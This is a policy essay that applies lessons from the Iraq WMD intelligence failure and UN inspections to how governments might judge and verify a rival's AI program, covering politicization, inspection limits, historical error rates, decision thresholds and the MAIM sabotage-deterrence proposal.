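Officials can mislead the public even if they never influence an analyst. In June 2008 the Senate committee published *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated*, which compared officials' statements with the intelligence they had at the time. It focused on five major speeches by Bush, Cheney and Powell.

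Rockefeller (2008), the committee's Democratic chairman, summarized the results in a speech, *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*. Many of the statements matched the intelligence, though the intelligence was wrong. When officials talked about weapons, they often left out the agencies' doubts and dissents. Other claims lacked adequate support, including Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's claim that Iraq had weapons facilities buried too deep for conventional bombs. The intelligence also did not support suggestions that Iraq was al-Qaeda's partner, and it contradicted claims that Saddam was prepared to give terrorists weapons to attack the United States. The committee approved the report 10 to 5 and did not judge why officials had made these claims, but Rockefeller accused them in his speech of driving a message and stopping at nothing.

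He also noted that any president can declassify evidence that supports a policy, while anyone else who reveals classified evidence against it risks prosecution. This advantage would matter at least as much for a judgment about a foreign AI program, since most of the evidence would probably be secret.

Some of the claims about al-Qaeda came from the Pentagon's policy office under Douglas Feith. The Defense Department's inspector general reported in February 2007 that this office had written its own intelligence assessments, some of which contradicted the agencies' consensus. In September 2002 the office briefed the White House without Tenet's knowledge and included material it had left out when it briefed him, according to *Statement of Senator Carl Levin at the Senate Armed Services Committee Briefing* (Levin, 2007). Among its findings, the office told the White House that Iraq and al-Qaeda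 had a "mature symbiotic relationship". Levin was a longtime critic of the office, but he was quoting the inspector general's answers.

The inspector general called the work "inappropriate", though neither illegal nor unauthorized, because the assessments did not clearly show that they differed from the agencies' consensus. Feith thought it was "bizarre" to call authorized activities inappropriate (Fox News, *Pentagon defends pre-Iraq war intelligence*). A Pentagon spokesman defended the value of challenging analysts, and said that officials' questions had led some analysts to reread old reports and find information they had overlooked (Miles, 2007, *IG Report*). The spokesman had a point, since the agencies badly needed someone to challenge their assumptions about weapons. But challenging analysts is different from briefing the White House without telling them. If Feith's staff had given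 Tenet the same briefing and marked where they disagreed with the CIA, the agencies could have answered.

In Britain, the Chilcot inquiry criticized both politicians and intelligence officials. Tony Blair's foreword to the September 2002 dossier called Iraq a "current and serious threat to the UK national interest". The inquiry concluded that this was Blair's own belief, not the view of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which thought Iraq's capabilities and intentions were limited to the regional balance of power and its internal problems (The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war*). But the committee should have told Blair that the intelligence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still making chemical and biological weapons (Thornton's *Chilcot report system under strain*), and its failure to do so let him overstate the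 evidence in good faith.

Rovner quotes a communications official on Blair's staff who suggested publishing the dossier in the Joint Intelligence Committee's name because that "makes it more interesting to the media". A government that wants to persuade people that a rival's AI program is dangerous will have the same reason to put its intelligence agencies' names on the case.

### Playing a threat down

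Officials sometimes want a threat to look smaller. Before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Kennedy administration publicly played down the possibility of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The intelligence agencies then judged that the Soviet Union probably would not send any. Pillar points out that the officials who approved this estimate knew the opposite conclusion would have been unwelcome.

A few months later, analysts drafted a pessimistic estimate on Vietnam. The Director of Central Intelligence, John McCone, told them to take account of the views of more optimistic policy officials. This was direct politicization, and it led the analysts to revise the estimate into a false reassurance. When the situation got worse, McCone apologized to them and promised not to do it again.

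Later in the war, military commanders wanted a low figure for the number of enemy troops. Intelligence officers had thought certain militias should be counted, but they agreed to an estimate that defined them out of the total. The fuller picture appeared only in the footnotes and back pages. An AI estimate could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a Chinese laboratory uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain a model and another 8 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. If a halt begins at 10^26, the laboratory is over the limit only if analysts count both stages. A government that wanted the halt to survive would have a reason to count only pretraining.

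A government can have other reasons to play down a rival's AI program. The US government, for example, may want to sell chips to China, avoid imposing costly rules on American companies, or claim that America is safely ahead. A government that negotiated a halt would also look foolish if the other side soon broke it. Investigators looking for politicization should therefore check which answer officials wanted rather than assume it was the alarming one.

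### Who would judge an AI program

In October 2026 President Donald Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Two weeks later, Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force was focusing on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

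Clayton therefore oversees the agencies that would assess a Chinese AI program while helping to shape American AI policy. This does not show that any judgment has been distorted, and the task force's early work has been mostly domestic. The arrangement may even help analysts learn sooner which questions matter. The Silberman-Robb Commission thought some such tension was unavoidable, because an intelligence chief must be close to the president to be useful but may lose objectivity as a result. When the agencies feel they must be part of the president's team, analysts may stop voicing dissent.

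The pressure could go either way. A task force meant to keep America ahead might welcome a report that China is catching up, because that would help justify spending more and regulating less. It might also welcome a report that China is far behind, because that would suggest its policies are working. The announcement came a week after AI executives signed a voluntary accord that Trump said would in effect let the industry police itself. Evidence that AI was becoming dangerous much faster than expected could embarrass the people relying on that accord.

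The agencies' public language about AI was already mild. *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that their 2026 threat assessment describes AI's dangers in three short passages, one of which calls human control essential. None of the passages mentions superintelligence or human extinction. Klippenstein thinks the agencies are being sensible. They might also have been avoiding an unwelcome subject, but the task force cannot explain the mild language, because the agencies published the assessment before the task force existed.

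Pillar suggests making intelligence services answer to the legislature as much as to the president, though the two might disagree. A smaller step would be to have someone outside the task force sign any judgment about a rival's AI program, and to send it to the congressional intelligence committees and the White House on the same day. The agencies could also keep a list of the questions officials ask them. If officials had asked ten times whether a Chinese laboratory was close to automating its research, and never whether it was struggling, a reader of the list would know why the files contained so much alarming material.

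Commercial interests complicate the judgment further, because the best technical experts often work for a rival of the laboratory under suspicion. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Klippenstein notes that LeCun had an interest too, since he championed models that anyone can download, which a licensing law would hit hardest. Commercial interests also affect judgments about China. An American company that sells access to its models would benefit if the government restricted free Chinese ones, while a chipmaker that wants Chinese customers would benefit from a reassuring finding.

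Excluding the companies would leave agencies without much of the expertise they need. Agencies could instead ask companies for measurements and draw the conclusions themselves. They could also remove the names from test results for several Chinese and American models before asking a company's engineers which models looked dangerous. If the engineers' answers changed once they learned which models were Chinese, the agency would know to give those answers less weight.

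### When a shock meets a ready plan

Policymakers' preferences can also change suddenly. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, argues that the September 11 attacks put one faction in control of American foreign policy. Its members had been calling for Saddam's removal since the late 1990s, while Bush had campaigned on a "humble" foreign policy. The faction had a plan ready, and the attacks seemed to confirm its general view that rogue states were dangerous and that America should use its power against them, even though Iraq had nothing to do with the attacks.

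The post, whose author does not claim to be an expert, suggests that an AI disaster could have a similar effect. A serious case of misuse, for example, might empower people who worry mainly about AI systems rapidly improving themselves and taking control. One commenter concludes that people should invest now in clear plans for governing AI after such a shock. Another objects that the post ignores oil as a motive for the war. No one can prove that the United States would not have invaded without the attacks, but the argument helps explain why the policy changed so much faster than the evidence about Iraq.

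A shock can also help people who want fewer restrictions. When DeepSeek's cheap and capable model caused alarm in early 2025, many people argued that if a laboratory could do so much with few chips, each chip was more valuable and export controls mattered more. Another commenter thinks the episode nevertheless strengthened Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other opponents of controls, because it made the Biden administration's policies look ineffective.

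Analysts can protect themselves by asking how strongly the shock supports the claim they are judging. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a Chinese laboratory has a model that can do most of its own research, and then an American company's AI system causes a major power failure. If they raise their estimate to 60% because of the accident, they are implying that the accident was three and a half times as likely if the Chinese laboratory had such a model as if it did not. They would struggle to defend that figure, since the accident happened in another country and involved another company's system.

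## Checking the judgment with inspectors and other states

UN inspectors tested the American and British judgments about Iraq before the war. From November 27, 2002, to March 17, 2003, UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA made 237 inspections at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The inspectors found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and some remnants of old programs, but no stockpiles and no revived nuclear program.

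British intelligence had expected Iraq to obstruct any inspectors it let back in, according to the Iraq Inquiry (Chilcot, 2016). But Iraq mostly let them work. In January 2003, UNMOVIC head Hans Blix told the Security Council that his teams had reached every site they wanted to inspect, promptly in all but one case, according to UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003).

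### What the inspectors found

The IAEA's teams averaged only 14 inspectors and other experts, but they inspected more than 1,600 buildings, mostly without warning. They also sampled Iraq's main rivers for traces of nuclear work. The river survey detected radioactive substances that Iraq was legally using in medicine, which confirmed that the method was sensitive, according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003). When a method is known to be sensitive, finding no trace of nuclear work is stronger evidence that there was none.

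UNMOVIC found 14 empty rocket warheads that could have carried chemical agents, and Iraq reported four more. The inspectors also found at most a liter of a chemical used to make mustard agent. Iraq had declared 131 imported missile engines, but UNMOVIC concluded that it had imported 380. Some finds supported Iraq's account. Iraq said it had destroyed 157 biological bombs in 1991, and excavations at the site accounted for 128 of them, including two that still contained anthrax.

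Inspectors also visited many sites that intelligence services had named. Blix said they found something at only three, and none of it was a weapon of mass destruction (Los Angeles Times, 2003). An IAEA article lists the finds as a stash of nuclear documents, some missile boosters and several empty chemical warheads.

If an informant names a building and inspectors find nothing suspicious there, analysts should be less confident that the weapons exist and put less trust in the informant's other reports. The American and British governments could have re-evaluated their sources this way in February 2003. Lord Butler's committee was surprised that British officials did not re-evaluate their intelligence as the negative inspection results accumulated.

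### The reports of March 7

Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported to the Security Council on March 7, twelve days before the invasion. The table compares the main suspicions about Iraq with their findings, taken from the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* and Blix's *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003).

| Suspicion | What inspectors examined | What they reported |
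|---|---|---|
| Iraq has mobile germ-weapon plants | Declared and undeclared sites | Food-testing laboratories, workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment, but no banned activity |
| Iraq hides weapons work underground | Buildings, using ground-penetrating radar in several places | No underground chemical or biological plants or stores |
| The aluminum tubes are for centrifuges | Design papers, purchase records and committee minutes | Probably not, and Iraq would have had trouble adapting them |
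| Iraq is buying magnets for centrifuges | Magnets of 12 designs | No sign of this so far. None of the declared magnets could be used directly in a centrifuge bearing. |
| Iraq tried to buy uranium from Niger | The supposed documents, compared with real letters from Niger's government | The documents were not authentic |
| Iraq has rebuilt nuclear sites since 1998 | Buildings identified from satellite pictures | No resumed nuclear activity |
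| The Al Samoud 2 missile exceeds the UN limit | Calculations by an international panel | It did, and Iraq had begun destroying the missiles |

ElBaradei told the Council that his inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons program. Blix was more guarded, reporting that Iraq had handed over few new documents and that only 10 of the 38 people UNMOVIC had asked to interview in private had agreed to its terms. He said Iraq had become much more active since the end of January, but this could not count as the immediate cooperation the Council had demanded. He thought inspectors would need months to resolve the main remaining questions, even with Iraq's help.

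### Why Washington and London did not change their minds

Some officials dismissed the inspections before they began. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Cheney said that the inspectors' return would provide "no assurance whatsoever" that Iraq was complying, and Rumsfeld said it would be a "sham". When the inspectors found little, many people concluded only that Iraq was better at hiding things than the inspectors were at finding them. But the lack of findings should have made them slightly less sure that Iraq had weapons, even if the search was likely to miss hidden ones.

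The Iraq Inquiry found that neither the Joint Intelligence Committee nor policymakers in Britain ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons. Blix said in June 2003 that it was puzzling to have "100 percent certainty" about the weapons and "zero certainty about where they are", according to RFE/RL (2003).

The American and British governments also wanted Iraq to prove that it had disarmed. The inspectors were reporting on stocks and production, but Powell answered on March 7 with a claim about intent. He told the Council that the question was whether Iraq's leaders had decided to give up their weapons, and that more inspectors or more time could not answer it. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003), he argued that if Iraq wanted to disarm, it would present its mobile germ laboratories and nobody would need to search for them. That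 argument assumes the laboratories existed, since Iraq could not have presented laboratories it did not have.

Powell and the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which had voluntarily given up its nuclear weapons and helped inspectors confirm it. Blix had pointed out in February that South Africa still took two years to win the world's confidence. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 and now could not document the destruction. Blix suspected that more records existed, since Iraq could name many of the people who had taken part.

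Iraq had a duty to account for its old weapons, and Blix never disputed this. But in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003), he warned against concluding that something exists just because it is unaccounted for. A state can break an agreement by failing to prove its innocence, but that failure may be only weak evidence of guilt.

The American military timetable left the inspectors little time to change anyone's mind. At the end of January 2003, Blair accepted a US plan to attack by mid-March, and the Iraq Inquiry concluded that the US administration alone determined the timing. British officials had recognized in July 2002 that UNMOVIC's work program might not fit American war plans, but the final paper for ministers did not address the problem. Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, had also reported that Washington meant to set the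 requirements for inspections so high that Iraq could not use inspections to delay US policy.

By March more than 200,000 American and British troops were in the region. Blix wanted inspections to continue for months, but the administration was not prepared to allow it. On March 19, the day the invasion began, Blix presented his list of remaining disarmament tasks to the Council and said he regretted that inspections had run out of time (UN News' *Outlining disarmament tasks for Iraq, Blix laments lack of time for inspections*). The Iraq Inquiry judged that diplomatic options remained and that the war was therefore not a last resort.

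### Reasons to doubt the inspectors

Inspectors had been wrong about Iraq before. Powell reminded the Council that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from concluding that Iraq had no nuclear program. Iraq then hid its biological program from UNSCOM until 1995. Blix acknowledged that Iraq had declared almost all the weapons destroyed before 1998. Inspectors therefore had a poor record of finding hidden weapons, though there may have been few left to find.

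The interviews were unreliable too. Straw said Iraq had threatened the people UNMOVIC and the IAEA interviewed in private and told them the walls had microphones. By the time UNMOVIC left, it had conducted only 14 of the 54 private interviews it had requested. It had not yet spoken to scientists who said they had helped destroy Iraq's anthrax.

Spain's foreign minister, Ana Palacio, supported the American position, but she thought inspectors might be able to deal with nuclear material and missiles even if Iraq resisted, though not with chemical and biological weapons. This distinction makes sense because nuclear plants tend to be large, expensive and dependent on imports, while a biological program can be hidden inside an ordinary factory. ElBaradei's findings therefore deserved more weight than Blix's, and governments that still believed Iraq had the nerve agent should at least have become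 much less sure about the nuclear program.

The doubters were also right that Iraq had admitted inspectors only because it feared an invasion. Blix said its cooperation on access "may well be due to the strong outside pressure". Even France and Russia, which opposed the war, gave the troops some of the credit. This was a serious argument against inspections with no end date, because an army cannot wait on a border forever, but it was not evidence that Iraq had weapons.

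The mistake of 1991 gave less reason to doubt the inspectors in 2003 than it seemed to. ElBaradei's staff had studied Iraq's nuclear program for years since then and knew many of the people and machines involved. The American search after the invasion also tested the inspectors' work. It was planned to cost $900 million over 15 months, compared with $25 million to $30 million a year for UNSCOM, but by the end of 2003 it had found little that was new. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace concluded that UN inspectors had been in the process of finding what was there.

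### Who could declare Iraq in breach?

In Resolution 1441, adopted on November 8, 2002, the Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. False statements or omissions in Iraq's declaration, together with a failure to cooperate fully, would be a "further material breach" of its obligations. The Council deliberately left it unclear who would decide whether Iraq had committed such a breach. When the resolution passed, the American ambassador said it did not prevent any country from acting itself to enforce the Council's earlier demands.

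Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, at first thought that only the Security Council could decide, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2016). Chilcot (2016) said in *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* that Goldsmith later came to the "better view" that Britain had, on balance, a secure legal basis for war without another resolution. But Blair himself had to be satisfied that Iraq was in breach. On March 14, Goldsmith's office asked him to confirm this, and an aide replied the next day that it was Blair's "unequivocal view".

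The Iraq Inquiry's *Executive Summary* calls the reply perfunctory. The government made no other formal record of the decision, and Blair's precise grounds are still unclear. Goldsmith could have asked Blair to list each false statement and the evidence against it. An accurate list would have included the undeclared missile engines, which were a violation but not the danger ministers had described to the public.

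Other governments drew different conclusions from the inspectors' reports. Straw pointed out on March 7 that no minister had said Iraq was complying fully, but Germany, France, Russia and China wanted inspections to continue. France proposed that inspectors rank the remaining tasks, report every three weeks and work to a timetable of 120 days or less. Germany noted that Iraq had begun destroying its missiles after Blix set a deadline, and suggested deadlines for the other problems.

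Most of these governments had chosen their side before the meeting, so their speeches reveal little about how they weighed the new findings. The undecided members' speeches are more informative. Chile called Iraq's cooperation inadequate but wanted more inspections, with a time limit. Angola observed that Iraq usually made progress when it faced specific tasks and dates. Both accepted much of the American complaint about Iraq's behavior but not that it justified an immediate war.

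### What an AI inspection would need

An outside body inspecting an AI program would need a definition of what was forbidden and a list of the country's chips and data centers to check against. It would also need the right to arrive without warning, read training records, test models and interview staff in private. Resolution 1441 gave UNMOVIC and the IAEA comparable rights in Iraq, but China and the United States would have to consent to such inspections.

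The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would set up a technical body to check compliance with its limits on AI training. Members could ask for challenge inspections, which are visits to sites where they suspect violations. They would also contribute information from their own intelligence services.

Governments might be reluctant to share that information. Blix told the Council he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors. The IAEA repeatedly asked governments for leads it could act on. It received somewhat more toward the end, but they were still limited in kind and extent. If an informant told an American agency about a secret Chinese data center, the agency might hesitate to name the building to a body with Chinese members.

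Palacio's distinction also applies to AI. A large data center is like a nuclear plant, because it is hard to hide and inspectors can count what is inside. A finished model is more like a stock of germs, because it is easy to hide. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) would take up one terabyte at one byte per parameter, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors could therefore count a laboratory's chips and still not be sure they had seen its best model.

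Evaluators who work inside a company for months would have a better chance. METR has already done some of this at Anthropic. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). These evaluators could not see what a Chinese laboratory was doing, and the Chinese government would have little reason to believe their reports on American companies. But their work would show how much an evaluator with good access can miss, which both governments would need to know before relying on inspections of each other.

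### Visits and the speed of AI

The inspectors in Iraq worked for almost 16 weeks and needed months more. An AI program could change a great deal in that time. At its recent pace, OpenAI could take less than 16 weeks to reach the range of pretraining loss that Pachocki singled out.

A laboratory might also complete a forbidden training run between two visits. If inspectors visit at fixed intervals and a run is equally likely to begin on any day, the chance that no visit falls during a run shorter than the interval is 1 − (run length / interval).

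| Time between visits | Chance of missing a 90-day run | Chance of missing a 20-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0% | 33% |
| 120 days | 25% | 83% |
| 365 days | 75% | 95% |

A laboratory that knew the inspection schedule could further improve its chances of finishing a short training run undetected by starting just after the inspectors left. Inspectors might later discover the run from the site's records, if the laboratory had not altered them, but by then it would already have the model.

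ElBaradei said the IAEA would make surprise inspections in Iraq and use cameras 24 hours a day to watch machines that might be capable of making centrifuge parts. For AI, the equivalent of the cameras might be sealed meters on a data center's power supply or devices that record how its chips are working. These could alert inspectors to a large training run while it was under way. They would be much less useful for detecting a new training method that needed few chips.

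### What exists at the end of 2026

No international body can inspect a rival's AI program. Governments have made voluntary promises instead. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

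The two countries already talk about AI. In July 2026, Chinese officials used one set of talks to defend distillation as a standard technique, according to the Reuters investigation of Chinese laboratories. Such talks let an accused government answer, which could help clear up a simple misunderstanding, but they don't let the other side check whether the answer is true.

If American agencies concluded today that a Chinese laboratory had crossed a dangerous threshold, they could ask an ally to review the evidence. To get an independent opinion, they would have to hand over the raw material without their own conclusion and ask the ally to identify any sources the two countries shared. But even a careful ally could only judge the same intercepts and satellite pictures, and could not inspect the laboratory.

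## Deciding whether to act when the judgment may be wrong

Allies and inspectors can catch some mistakes, but even a government that checks everything it can will sometimes be wrong. So it has to decide how likely a threat must be before it acts. People study the 2003 Iraq judgment because it failed, which makes it a poor guide to how often such judgments fail.

### How often American agencies were wrong

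The most detailed count, *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), examined close to 200 American judgments, made between 1957 and 1966, about whether foreign countries wanted nuclear weapons or would seek them later. Nearly 80% were correct. The numbers below are calculated from the accuracy rates in its online appendix.

| Period | Alarming judgments | False alarms among them | Reassuring judgments | Misses among them |
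|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1958 | 32 | 18 | 11 | 4 |
| 1960–1966 | 51 | 8 | 105 | 13 |
| Total | 83 | 26 | 116 | 17 |

False alarms outnumbered misses overall, but only because of the first two years. In the 1960s the agencies had more misses than false alarms. They were also right more often when they were certain. In 1957 and 1958 they treated an outcome as certain 14 times and were right six times, while in the 1960s they were right 29 times out of 31.

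The study credits this improvement to learning from early failures. In the 1950s the agencies wrongly suspected Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany at least twice each, but they later judged all seven much more accurately. These countries were friendly and fairly open, so false alarms aren't limited to hostile dictatorships. Staff changes don't seem to explain the improvement, because accuracy jumped between 1958 and 1960 with no noticeable turnover on the board that supervised the estimates.

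The agencies judged the same countries every year or two, which gave them many chances to notice their mistakes. This repetition also makes the 199 judgments weaker evidence than 199 independent ones would be, since 40 of them concern just two countries, West Germany and Japan. Another 54 were too vague to score.

*Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper, found a stronger tendency to exaggerate. It covered 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons, and found that the United States had overestimated their programs much more often than it had underestimated them or judged them correctly, mainly for policy reasons. But a sample of countries that tried to build the bomb leaves out all false alarms about countries that never tried, and all correct judgments that a country was not trying.

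*Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* compares American, British and West German judgments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. Clear overestimates were a minority and tended to occur when analysts expected an arms race. Days after China's first nuclear test in October 1964, for example, American agencies thought India would more likely than not decide to build weapons within a few years. They gave no warning before India tested a device in May 1974. In Argentina they seem to have missed a secret uranium enrichment plant, yet correctly judged that the country had little reason to build a bomb. Better information did not reliably make any of the three countries' agencies more accurate.

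The best-known cases include errors in both directions.

| Case | What American officials believed | What was true | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic bomb | It would most probably come in 1953 | The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949 | Miss |
| The "missile gap" of the late 1950s | The Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles | By 1961 satellite pictures had shown that it had very few | False alarm |
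| Soviet germ weapons in the 1970s and 1980s | Moscow was probably violating the treaty that banned them | The program was far larger than the West knew until a scientist defected in 1989 | Miss, mainly of scale |
| Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 | It was modest | It was much larger and more advanced | Miss |
| Iraq's weapons in 2002 | Iraq had stockpiles and was rebuilding its nuclear program | It had neither stockpiles nor a revived program | False alarm |

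The 1953 date comes from War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, which also reports that General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years. North Korea's missiles may be a more recent case of a rival moving faster than predicted. According to Good Authority, President Trump was reportedly told early in his first term that he had at least four years to stop North Korea from developing a missile that could hit an American city. North Korea tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017.

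A government can't correct for all this by discounting every alarm, because the same agencies overstated the threat in 1958 and understated it a few years later. A discount based on the Iraq error would have made the underestimates worse.

### How likely is likely enough?

If a government acts on a false alarm, it suffers some loss F. If it fails to act on a real threat, it ends up worse off by some amount M than if it had acted in time. If p is the probability that the threat is real, the expected loss from acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected loss from holding back is p × M. Acting is better when p is greater than F / (F + M).

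If failing to act against a dangerous program is four times as bad as acting against a harmless one, the government should act whenever the probability of danger is above 20%. If acting against a harmless program is four times as bad, it should wait until the probability passes 80%. Two officials can therefore agree that the probability is 50% and still disagree about what to do. Nobody can measure precisely how bad each error would be, and an official who already wants a war can pick numbers that justify one, but colleagues can challenge numbers more easily than a general appeal to prudence.

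The rule assumes that the action works. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, but an attack would stop a real program only half the time, the required probability doubles from 20% to 40%. This calculation assumes that the attack itself does the same harm whether or not the threat is real.

American officials in 2002 made the calculation harder by speaking of "weapons of mass destruction" as one danger. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out that this combined the high likelihood of chemical weapons, which it considered a minor threat, with the enormous danger of nuclear weapons, for which there was no evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a war would do 10 units of harm, while chemical weapons would do 2 if left alone and nuclear weapons would do 50. If the chance of chemical weapons is 80% and the chance of nuclear weapons is 10%, the war would prevent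 an expected 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.6 units of harm, which is less than it would do. But an official who hears of an 80% chance of "weapons of mass destruction" and thinks of nuclear weapons will expect the war to prevent 0.8 × 50 = 40 units, and will favor it.

Analysts can also apply the rule without telling anyone. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, Cold War analysts sometimes leaned toward the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only bring "over insurance". Leaning this way is reasonable when making a decision, but it produces a bad estimate. If an analyst raises a probability from 15% to 30% because a miss would be terrible, and a president sets a low threshold of 20% for the same reason, they have counted the harm of a miss twice. The president will act even though the analyst's original estimate of 15%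 was below the threshold.

### False alarms add up

When dangerous programs are rare, even a good test flags mostly harmless ones. Imagine 1,000 AI programs, of which 50, or 5%, have crossed a dangerous threshold. A test correctly flags 90% of those 50, or 45 programs, but wrongly flags 10% of the other 950, or 95 programs. Only 45 of the 140 flagged programs, about 32%, are dangerous. That flag alone would be enough for a government that acts at a 20% probability of danger, but not for one that requires 80%. A second test with the same error rates would raise the probability to 81%, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's.

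Governments also have to make these judgments year after year. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If two rivals watch each other, each with that error rate, the chance that at least one of them raises a false alarm in that time is about 64%. To keep the ten-year risk for one country near 10%, its agencies would have to cut the yearly chance to about 1%.

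All of these calculations need an unbiased estimate of p. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that national security officials have biases about uncertainty that are common among the general public, including overconfidence, and that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. The Canadian intelligence analysts, by contrast, were too cautious. An agency would do better to measure its own staff's bias than to assume its direction.

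### The one percent doctrine

After September 11, Vice President Cheney reportedly held that the United States should treat some very unlikely dangers as if they were certain. *What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) calls the invasion of Iraq the prime example of this "one percent doctrine".

Acting on a 1% probability makes sense only if missing a real threat is at least 99 times as bad as acting on a false alarm. That could easily be true of searching a cargo ship for a nuclear bomb, since a needless search does little harm. For an invasion, missing a real threat would have to be at least 99 times as bad as a needless war.

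With a threshold this low, evidence has almost no effect on the decision. If an analyst began 80% sure that Iraq had weapons, and four independent searches, each 70% likely to find them if they existed, found nothing, the analyst would still put the chance at about 3%. Under the doctrine, that would be grounds for war.

President Bush said in October 2002 that there was "every reason to assume the worst". The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace accepts planning for the worst case but objects to acting on it, partly because a government could assume the worst about many countries, which in 2002 included North Korea, Iran and Pakistan. A state that is busy with one unlikely threat may miss a more serious one. An enemy can also manipulate a government that acts on worst-case assumptions by exaggerating its own strength.

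Rumsfeld later said that the coalition had acted without dramatic new evidence, because after September 11 "we saw the existing evidence in a new light". In the rule's terms, the attacks had lowered the government's threshold for acting more than they had raised the probability. After such a shock, a government may reasonably decide that it had underrated M. But it should then tell its legislature that the danger is unlikely but too terrible to risk. American officials instead mostly told Congress and the public that they knew Iraq had the weapons.

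### Can a mistaken war be rational?

Debs and Monteiro argue that uncertainty about a hidden program can lead to a preventive war even if everyone is rational. In their model, a ruler decides whether to invest in weapons that cost money now and bring power only later. An enemy watches for signs of the program and can attack before the weapons are ready. If the enemy could see everything, there would be no war, because the threat of attack would persuade the ruler not to start the program. When the enemy can't see clearly, the ruler may be tempted to build in secret, and the enemy may attack a ruler who has built nothing.

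Suppose, using invented figures, that a ruler would gain 20 units from finishing a weapon and lose 1 if the enemy discovered and destroyed the program, and that the enemy discovers nine programs in ten. If the enemy attacks only when it has proof, the ruler's expected gain from building in secret is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 units, so the ruler should try it. To deter the ruler, the enemy has to attack sometimes without proof, and some of those attacks will be mistakes.

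In Debs and Monteiro's model, war becomes more likely as information gets worse and as the feared shift in power grows relative to the losses expected from attacking. They use this to explain why the United States invaded Iraq and not North Korea, which did have a nuclear program. North Korea could have inflicted heavy damage on America's allies with conventional weapons. Because it was already hard to attack, a bomb would also have shifted power less.

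David Lake, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied that the Bush administration had been certain that Iraq was developing the weapons, and had been wrong. Lake also thought the administration had been irrational to ignore the cost of governing Iraq after the invasion. Debs and Monteiro answered that officials could not be sure that Iraq had a program but could not rule one out, and that this was enough. They added that explaining the war did not mean endorsing it.

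Lake better describes how officials talked, and probably how many of them thought. The British government, for example, never examined the possibility that Iraq had disarmed. Lake's point about costs also fits the decision rule, because officials who leave out the occupation will underestimate F and set the threshold too low. But Debs and Monteiro identify a danger that better analysis would not remove. Jervis thinks careful analysts in 2002 would still have considered active programs probable. A government with a low enough threshold would have gone to war on that estimate.

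### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

An AI program that could upset the balance of power and that outsiders can barely see into has both features that make war more likely in this model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose to manage the danger through a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is the executive who estimated how many chips DeepSeek had. Under MAIM, if a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, and knowing this should deter every state from trying.

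Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain why a state might sabotage a rival's AI program. A state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless, and no rival could trust a promise not to do so. Sabotage is also practical for now, because the largest data centers are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile.

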